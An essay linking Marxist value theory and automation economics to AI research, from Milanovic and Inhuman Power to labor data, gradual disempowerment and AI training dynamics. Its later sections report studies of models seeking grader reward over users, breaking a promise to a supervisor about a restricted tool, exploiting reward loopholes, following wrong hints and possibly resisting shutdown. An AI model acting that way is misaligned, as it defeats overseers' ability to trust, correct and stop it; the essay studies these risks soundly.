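Suppose firms spend 400 on machines and materials and 100 on wages, and their workers produce a surplus of 100. The rate of profit is 100/500, or 20 percent. The firms then replace half their workers with machines, so they spend 450 on machines and materials and 50 on wages. If each remaining worker produces as much surplus as before, the total is 50 and the rate of profit is 10 percent. Once the firms spend all 500 on machines and materials, they have no workers, no surplus value and no profit. Each firm still has a reason to automate, because the first to do so makes extra profit for a while.

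The economist Branko Milanovic considers a way out in *Artificial intelligence and future of capitalism*, which Jacobin published under another title in July 2026. He divides the economy into an automated part and a part where people do the work. Suppose there are two industries like the one above, with a combined surplus of 200 on a capital of 1,000. One automates completely and spends 500 on machines. All its workers move to the other, which now spends 300 on machines and 200 on wages and produces a surplus of 200. The overall rate of profit is still 20 percent. Since competition evens out profit rates, each industry makes a profit of 100, including the one that employs nobody. If only half the displaced workers find new jobs, the surplus is 150 and the rate falls to 15 percent.

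Milanovic expects the new jobs to be in fields such as nursing, cooking and teaching, where people may prefer a human even if a machine does equally well. He doubts, for example, that anyone would admire an AI-generated ice-skater as much as a real one. One of his readers replied that children who grow up with AI-made music and writing may not share this preference.

Milanovic thinks mainstream economics leads to the same problem, since without wages it is unclear who would buy the products. Another reader answered with a result from the Polish economist Michał Kalecki, that profits equal what owners invest plus what they consume. This assumes that workers spend everything they earn, and it leaves out government and foreign trade. If the owners of fully automated factories buy 60 worth of new machines and 40 worth of yachts from one another, they make a profit of 100 without workers or wages.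 Such an economy could keep going as long as the owners kept spending.

### Could a machine be a worker?

*Inhuman Power* gives a different answer, building on a question Kjøsen raised in an earlier paper, "Do Androids Dream of Surplus Value?" According to Socialist Studies' *The Night Shift*, that paper treats even sophisticated robots as dead labor, which cannot produce surplus value. The book asks whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to work in many unrelated fields, would be an exception.

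Marx thought that only humans labor, because only they imagine a result before producing it and can take up almost any task. Dyer-Witheford, Kjøsen and Steinhoff find this too narrow, according to *Marxism and Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of their book. Animals are more intelligent than Marx believed, and AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, made moves that people would have called creative in a human player. But they do not count AlphaGo's play as labor, because labor-power is a general capacity to take up new tasks and AlphaGo could only play Go. An AGI would have that capacity.

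Having this capacity would still not be enough to create value, because a slave has it too, and on their view value depends on wage labor. The AGI would have to be free in Marx's double sense, legally able to sell its labor-power and with nothing else to sell. It would have to earn the money to buy the electricity and computing power it needs. If it worked ten hours a day for a wage that bought electricity worth four hours of labor, its employer would gain six hours of surplus labor, just as he would from a spinner. If software also made the employer's decisions, capital could continue with no people at all, and humanity would be what the book calls "outdated hardware".

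Owners seem to have no reason to agree to this arrangement. A company that owns an AGI already gets all the AGI's work for the price of the electricity, and would gain nothing by giving it the right to leave. The AGI would also need a reason to want to keep running. A spinner works at the mill to avoid going hungry, but the threat of being switched off would not make an AGI work unless it had aims that required it to stay on.

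The idea also has a strange consequence for the theory of value. While the company owns the AGI, the AGI's ten hours of work add no new value. If a court then declares it a legal person and it takes a wage equal to the cost of its electricity, the same ten hours create six hours of surplus, although the company's costs and output haven't changed. A Marxist can reply that value is a social relation, so a change in legal status should make a difference, but that difference would not appear in the company's accounts.

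### Two Marxist replies

In *The Relevance of Marx's Value Theory in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Ross (2023) defends the orthodox view that no machine, however clever, can be a source of surplus value, because machines are themselves commodities. If a robot costs £1,000 and its products sell for £1,200 over its lifetime, other firms will buy the same robot and produce more until the price of the products falls to £1,000 and the gain disappears. A robot that could maintain and copy itself for nothing would drive the price of its products to zero. A firm with a monopoly on the robot could keep charging the old price, but Ross argues that it would only be taking profit from competitors who still paid workers.

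The same competition should also eliminate the profit from hiring people, since firms could outbid one another for workers until wages absorbed the whole surplus. Ross answers that workers own no means of production, so they have to accept what employers offer. This may be true, but it attributes profit to bargaining power rather than to any special property of human labor.

Wright (2021), in *Why Machines Don't Create Value*, does look for a special property, and finds it in people's ability to work harder or smarter. If Uber used robot drivers and Lyft used human ones at equal cost, and customers started to want restaurant meals delivered, Lyft's drivers would notice and earn extra money while the robots went on carrying passengers. Wright concedes that future machines might notice too, and could then create value until they became obsolete. Ross asks whether ChatGPT would already count.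 Some AI agents may meet Wright's standard, since they can change their approach when the first one fails.

### Profit from scarce assets

Most economists would say Ross's price falls too far. Nobody would tie up £1,000 in a robot for ten years just to get £1,000 back. Firms stop buying robots once the return is no better than they could get elsewhere, so the price stays high enough to pay investors for waiting and for risk.

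Owners can earn much more than this if they control something scarce. Suppose robots are cheap but a town has enough electricity for only 100 of them, and each could earn £300 a year after its other costs. The owner of the power station can charge up to £30,000 a year for the electricity and take nearly all the gains. He would get this money whether or not anyone in the town worked for wages. (Planters who owned slaves made money from cotton, too.)

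This makes *Inhuman Power* more worrying than its own theory does. The labor theory of value implies that owners as a class can never profitably do without workers, which is reassuring about automation. But if owners can live on the returns from land, power stations and computer chips, nothing in the way profit works protects people from becoming unnecessary, even if machines never earn wages.

### Automation's dependence on people

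Pasquinelli (2025), in *Vectors for Workers*, doubts that capital can become independent of labor. He thinks Marxist explanations of automation have split into labor theories, which start from how people work, and value theories, which start from how capital makes a profit. Labor theories explain a machine's design by the tasks it takes over, as Charles Babbage did. Such a theory might explain why a spinning machine drew out and twisted fibers as spinners had done. Value theories explain which machines owners adopt. For example, the historian Andreas Malm argues that British mills switched from water to coal-fired steam, even though steam was no cheaper, because steam engines let owners move to towns and keep workers to a strict timetable.

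Pasquinelli wants to combine these theories and add two influences, workers' resistance and the measurement of their abilities. Strikes raise the cost of labor and give owners a reason to automate. Measurement can provide ideas for building the machines. In the 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built the Perceptron, an early neural network, using statistical methods psychologists had developed for mental tests.

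In Pasquinelli's view, today's AI models imitate the work of society as a whole, because developers train them on what millions of people have written, drawn and recorded. He concludes that AI is "never autonomous" and will always need new human work to learn from. His main evidence is model collapse, in which models get worse when trained on the output of earlier models. He wrote that it was already causing problems for language models.

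AI's progress since his November 2025 lecture has shown that he was wrong about this. Model collapse is a danger when developers use AI-generated text indiscriminately, but they can filter that text. They can also train models on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as writing a program that runs correctly. Models still depend on people to build the chips and run the power plants. This gives those workers some power, but it does little for a translator whose past work is already in the training data.

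### Are people becoming redundant?

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2.

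Progress of this kind can affect hiring long before agents succeed at every project. Suppose a client has 100 projects. A freelancer charges £100 for each, while an AI agent costs £5, plus £20 for someone to check the result. Hiring only freelancers costs £10,000. Trying the agent first costs £2,500, and the client then pays freelancers to do the projects it fails. At a success rate of 2.5 percent, the total is £12,250, so the agent isn't worth using. At 41.3 percent, the total is £8,370, and freelancers lose about two-fifths of the work. In this example, the agent saves money once it succeeds more than a quarter of the time.

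The index covers only projects that people can do remotely on a computer, so it reveals little about nursing or plumbing. It also measures what AI can do, but employers may be slow to use AI.

Call centers are a good place to look for actual job losses, because chatbots do much the same work. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that the number of call center jobs worldwide was 5.3 percent below its peak in December 2023. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. Moving jobs to cheaper countries can't fully explain it, since that would leave the world total about the same. But customers may also have called less because they could use websites and apps, so the timing doesn't prove that AI was responsible.

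The industry association in the Philippines says its firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025 (The Straits Times, *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?*, November 2026). The association has an interest in reporting good news, and its figure covers other outsourced office work as well as call centers. Employment can also grow in one country while it falls worldwide.

Revelio Labs also found that, in the middle-income countries it studied, half of the call center workers who left their jobs found other work in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay. So far this looks more like Dyer-Witheford's slow tsunami than a sudden collapse. But the strongest models came out only in November 2026, after Revelio Labs published its figures, so it is too early to see their effect on jobs.

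## Where the analogy between capital and AI breaks down

Capital acts only through people who work, manage, buy and enforce the law. AI systems can already do some of these things themselves, so Marx's account of capital may be a poor guide to how much power AI could hold. Capital and AI also differ in where their aims are located, whether they can plan and whether anyone can stop them.

### Dependence on people

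*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humanity could lose control of its future even if no AI system ever rebelled. According to the paper, economies and governments now serve people fairly well, partly because people vote, strike and boycott companies, but more because these systems need people's work. Farmers, drivers and baristas supply a cup of coffee to earn a living, and the customer can buy it because somebody pays her for her own work. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 percent of GDP, and workers' share of GDP has stayed near 60 percent for over a century.

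If AI did the work more cheaply, people would lose much of this influence. A strike doesn't threaten an employer who can use AI instead. A government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to care whether its citizens are healthy or have a say. Employers who insist on keeping people in charge lose business to rivals who don't. The change can also start before the technology is ready. If students expect software to replace translators, few will spend years learning the trade, and the shortage gives firms another reason to buy the software.

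People could become richer while directing a smaller share of the economy. Suppose an economy produces 100 and people's spending directs 70 of it. Years later it produces 1,000 and their spending directs 140. They can buy twice as much, but their share has fallen from 70 percent to 14 percent, and the rest may go into computing that serves no human purpose. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. They call it absolute disempowerment when people can no longer meet even their basic needs, for example because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

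The analogy is doubtful where it assumes that people will lose their power once their work is no longer needed. Pensioners do little of the work in a modern economy, yet they keep their pensions, largely because they vote. Norway is still a democracy, even though its government gets a great deal of money from oil, which needs few workers. Kulveit and his colleagues could reply that the state that pays the pensions still needs other people's work, and that Norway was a democracy long before it found oil. Several other oil states have never given their citizens much say. If that reply is right, people who want to keep their power should secure legal claims on the income from AI while their work is still needed.

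Faithful AI advisers might also help by warning people that they are losing control. Kulveit and his colleagues answer that aligning each system with its designers' intentions is not enough. An honest adviser may tell a company that removing people from charge is bad for the world, but the company may still be unable to afford to keep them there. Advisers would be more useful to a government that could bind all the competitors at once. But companies would use their growing wealth to influence that government, so Kulveit and his colleagues expect losses of control in the economy and in politics to reinforce each other. They do not estimate how likely this is.

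AI has also begun to take over part of the work of producing AI. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, examined this in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR also found that AI's own contribution to the research probably accounts for most of the gain. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

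AI depends on people less and less, but they still pay for AI research and decide what it is for. As this dependence shrinks, AI becomes more able than capital to hold power independently. Being able to hold power doesn't give AI a purpose for using it, but Kulveit and his colleagues' argument doesn't require AI systems to have aims of their own.

### Where the aims are

Capital's objective is scattered over many owners and their accounts, while any lasting dispositions an AI model has are in one trained system.

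*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tried to measure one such disposition, reward-seeking. In training, an automated grader scores what a model produces, and a reward-seeking model acts on what it believes this grader rewards. It is like a spinner who cares only about passing inspection. As long as the inspector checks everything that matters, her yarn is as good as that of a spinner who takes pride in her work, so nobody can tell the two spinners apart by looking at the yarn.

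To tell such models apart, Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. These taught the first copy that graders reward one programming style and users prefer another, and taught the second copy the reverse. If the first copy uses the first style in 80 percent of its programs and the second copy uses it in 30 percent, the model follows the grader by a margin of 50 percentage points. A model that followed its users would have a negative margin.

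Højmark and his colleagues applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run without safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader, even against users and OpenAI's leadership. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish its task. An early version broke the promise 40 percent of the time if it had learned that graders reward finishing the task, and 24 percent of the time if it had learned that they reward honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87 and 9 percent.

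When the researchers changed a belief the model held, the model changed its behavior in the way that would earn a higher score given that belief. This is better evidence of something like an aim than anything economists have found in a market. It also resembles M–C–M′, in which money turns from a means into an end, because developers use reward to get good work and the model comes to treat the reward as the goal.

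The evidence comes mainly from one training run, and the effect isn't universal. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a LessWrong post, tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3, whose developers publish versions from before and after this kind of training, but did not find it. The method also can't show why a model seeks reward. The model might value the grader's approval for its own sake, or seek it to keep developers from changing some other aim.

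### How training spreads a trait

Jon Elster rejected explanations that appeal to the needs of capital unless someone could show a feedback loop, and reinforcement learning is such a loop. A model produces many answers, a grader scores them, and an automatic procedure adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely, along with anything else those answers have in common.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with an equation that the geneticist George Price developed for natural selection. For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, it reads:

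Δ*T* = Cov(*ω*, *s*)

Here *s* is 1 for an answer with the trait and 0 for one without it, *T* is the share of answers with the trait, and *ω* is the factor by which a round of training multiplies an answer's probability. The covariance, Cov, is positive if training favors answers with the trait.

A hypothetical model agrees with a user's suggestion in 40 of every 100 answers. Of these 40, 30 are right and 10 are wrong. Of the other 60, 30 are right. One round of training makes every right answer 1.2 times as likely and every wrong answer 0.7 times as likely. The model now agrees in 30 × 1.2 + 10 × 0.7 = 43 of every 100 answers, although the grader checked only whether the answers were right.

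Soubki and colleagues found a much larger effect in a very small language model. They gave it multiple-choice arithmetic problems with a hint from the user and rewarded only correct answers. When at least half the hints in training were correct, the model followed almost every wrong hint in a later test. Each problem had four options, so following a hint that was right half the time earned more reward than guessing.

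That meets Elster's demand, because following hints raised the model's score, the higher score strengthened the habit, and nobody had intended it. But a trait can also spread without being useful. In a simulation, Soubki and his colleagues added a trait that had no effect on the reward but tended to occur in good answers. It also spread, which can't be explained by any benefit of the trait. A trait that appeared in no answers could not spread, so selection in training, like selection among firms, can only act on traits that already occur.

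This kind of analysis may explain why reward-seeking grows. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research set out a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work across many kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind of puzzle can earn reward half the time if training covers two kinds, but only 1 percent of the time if it covers a hundred. Working out what the grader rewards, by contrast, is useful in every case. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, likewise suggests that reward-seeking can become dominant even if it starts very rare, provided that training is diverse enough.

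Developers can study and alter this loop in ways that nobody can study or alter capital. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) predicts how reinforcement learning will change a language model's behavior, based on how common each behavior is beforehand and how much better it scores than the alternatives. With one constant fitted to a single run, its predictions of the gains in reward across 318 runs had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains. The same method could also forecast whether a different reward would make a given misbehavior more or less common. Economists cannot rerun an economy under different rules to test their predictions this way. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI use the loop deliberately, rewarding models for truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction in realistic situations to see whether these traits carry over to new situations.

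An AI system is less able than capital to hold power independently because its aims are in one place and its developer can retrain it. Reward-seeking models are an exception. They behave well whenever they predict that a grader will check, so retraining may only make them better at predicting when one will.

Copies of an AI model can also cooperate more easily than capitalists can, because every copy has the same aims. Fifty mill owners find it hard to keep an agreement because each gains by breaking it, a problem that ten thousand copies of one model with a shared goal would not have. But if each copy cared only about its own score, the copies might be as much at odds as the mill owners.

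### Planning ahead

The process that moves capital toward mills that exhaust their workers has no foresight. An AI agent might foresee a shortage of healthy spinners and accept a loss now to avoid a larger one later.

METR measures something related to this ability. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes successfully 50% of the time. In March 2025 the longest time horizon of any model was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. Another year at that rate would bring them to about 270 hours, or almost seven working weeks.

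A 27-hour programming job requires an agent to divide up the work, remember what it has tried and change its approach when something fails. But a computer can check the answers to most of these tasks, while keeping power over people would require an agent to do things that nobody can check quickly, such as judging whom to trust. Models are weaker at that kind of work. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

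Success half the time is also a low standard for a long plan. An agent with a 50 percent chance of succeeding at each task would complete five in a row, without retrying any, about 3 percent of the time. It would do much better if it could notice its failures and try again. It can often do this with software, but less often with people who have become suspicious.

Planning makes AI more able than capital to hold power independently, and the gap is widening quickly. But planning helps a system do this only if the system has an aim to plan for. An AI can plan far ahead and still do exactly what the user asked.

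### Owners and off switches

Nobody can switch capital off. In March 1933 the US government closed every bank in the country for about a week, but it had to reopen them because people and businesses needed them. The closure interrupted the movement of money but didn't end anyone's reason to seek profit. An AI system runs on particular computers, whose owner can disconnect them. OpenAI did something like this when it paused its training in July 2026. In this respect AI is much less able than capital to hold power independently.

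The difference narrows as people come to rely on the AI system, because it becomes harder to turn off. A firm that replaced its 40 clerks with software last month can turn it off and call them back. After five years, the clerks have other jobs and no one else knows how the accounts work. If training new staff would take six months and the firm has only enough money to last two, it can still turn off the software, but doing so would bankrupt it. Competition may have led its rivals to replace their clerks too, in which case the firm couldn't hire trained clerks from them.

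Owners can also lose control in smaller ways. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to work too fast and on too large a scale for people to supervise them closely. They add that some systems might "effectively own themselves". For instance, an agent could run a company whose directors sign whatever it sends them. The directors could still refuse, so the arrangement would last only as long as they profited from it or didn't look into it.

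Some models already have no single off switch. A developer that lets people download a model can't take the copies back. Each copy's owner can delete it, but stopping every copy would require thousands of separate decisions. A government that wanted to stop them all would face much the same difficulty as one that wanted every merchant to stop seeking profit.

An AI agent that can plan might predict that someone will switch it off before it finishes its task, and try to prevent that. Capital can't do this, though its owners can resist a law that would close their mills.

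### AI agents in a competitive market

AI agents may come to work inside the markets that already constrain their owners. In the model by Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, the agents that may divert computing care about the firm's profit, but also about a score from the unauthorized task, such as passing a test of their software without writing software that works. The owner knows this but can't enforce how the agent uses its computing time, and can't take back an hour it has already used. The agent therefore diverts computing until

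*m* × (profit from another hour of useful work) = (gain in score from another hour of diversion)

where *m* is the share of profits that people can expect to keep. If there is a chance *q* of a disaster that destroys a share *d* of everyone's income, then *m* = 1 − *qd*.

Prices restrain the agents through wages. When agents divert computing, firms have less useful AI work for their employees to build on, so they want fewer employees and wages fall. Cheaper labor makes each remaining hour of useful AI work more profitable, which gives the agents a reason to return to it. Human workers therefore bear part of the cost of restraining the agents, through lower wages.

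Suppose an hour of diversion is always worth 3 to an agent, and a disaster would destroy all income. When few agents divert, another hour of useful work earns 3.20 and the chance of disaster is 1 percent. That hour is worth 3.20 × 0.99, or about 3.17, so the agent does the useful work. When many agents divert, useful work is scarcer and an hour of it earns 3.30. This would bring agents back to useful work if the chance of disaster were still 1 percent, but it is now 10 percent, so the hour is worth only 2.97 and the agent diverts it.

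Low and high levels of diversion can each sustain themselves, because agents that expect little diversion do useful work, which keeps the danger low, while agents that expect a lot of diversion divert too. Two identical economies could therefore end up with very different amounts of misbehavior. Pinter assumes that a disaster hurts profits more than it hurts the agent's score, which seems reasonable if the agent gets its score today and the disaster would come later.

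Owners may also install too much AI. Each considers his own return but ignores how his extra computing adds to the danger for everyone, so people could be better off if all the owners cut back slightly together. Working hours in the mills posed a similar problem. But the opposite can happen when there are two industries. If AI makes consumer devices plentiful, software becomes relatively scarce and its price rises, which can draw the agents in software firms back to useful work. A tax on AI might therefore help in one industry but do harm in the other.

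Pinter had no data on how much AI agents divert, so he asked leading AI models for plausible values. Their central estimates implied a single outcome with fairly little diversion. This is weak evidence, since the models were predicting how systems like themselves would behave, and Pinter presents the exercise only as exploratory.

The discipline also works only on agents that care about profit. An agent that cared only about its score would divert every hour it could, whatever happened to wages. Markets may affect such an agent too, because customers and platforms decide which agents stay in use. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) treats the copies of an agent as a population and examines which behavior lets that population grow fastest.

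Suppose each copy of an agent either finishes its task whatever the consequences or stops to ask permission. In 80 percent of periods, customers keep only the copies that finish, and in the other 20 percent they keep only those that ask. If every copy always finishes, the agent has about an 11 percent chance of lasting ten periods, because it loses all its copies the first time customers want caution. The number of copies grows fastest in the long run if 80 percent finish and 20 percent ask. On these assumptions, the market preserves as much caution as customers reward, and competition would favor agents that never ask if customers stopped rewarding it.

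### Problems of capitalism and problems of technology

In *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (August 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders think people often blame AI for what the economy does with it. Their example is an AI assistant for doctors. It could give each doctor more time with patients, or the managers of a five-doctor practice could use it to give one doctor all the patients and dismiss the other four. The software might be identical in both cases, so the outcome depends on the managers and their incentives.

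Schneier and Sanders count mistakes and gullibility as technological problems, and unfair energy costs and unpaid use of publishers' work as problems of capitalism. They want governments to tax profits and redistribute them, enforce antitrust law and make companies pay for environmental damage. They oppose a pause in AI research because they think a pause neglects the social causes. As an alternative to commercial development, they point to Apertus, a model that Swiss public institutions trained on licensed data with public computers and hydropower.

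Their reforms would answer part of Kulveit and colleagues' argument, because taxes on AI profits could keep money flowing to people who had lost their wages. The reforms would do less to preserve those people's influence, because they would still have no work to withhold.

A reader who signed as "surprised" objected that the models' abilities are the problem. A model that makes hacking easy, or one day helps someone build a biological weapon, is dangerous whoever owns it. Giving it away, as Chinese developers do with models that Schneier and Sanders praise for their efficiency, lets more people use it. This seems right about misuse. A public laboratory could produce a model with the same abilities, and a person who wanted to hurt others with it wouldn't need a profit motive.

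Training can also go wrong for reasons unrelated to capitalism. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes language models trained on four kinds of task with hidden loopholes, such as a flawed measure of success or a chance to tamper with the reward. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to. A public laboratory that used the same tasks could expect the same result.

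Sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, has both commercial and technical causes. Schneier and Sanders attribute it to companies training models to please customers, which explains flattery in commercial chatbots well. But Soubki and colleagues trained a small model that had no customers, rewarding it only for correct arithmetic, and it still learned to follow wrong hints. Public ownership would have removed a company's reason to leave such a fault unfixed, and perhaps its reason to hurry, but somebody would still have had to think of testing the model with wrong hints.
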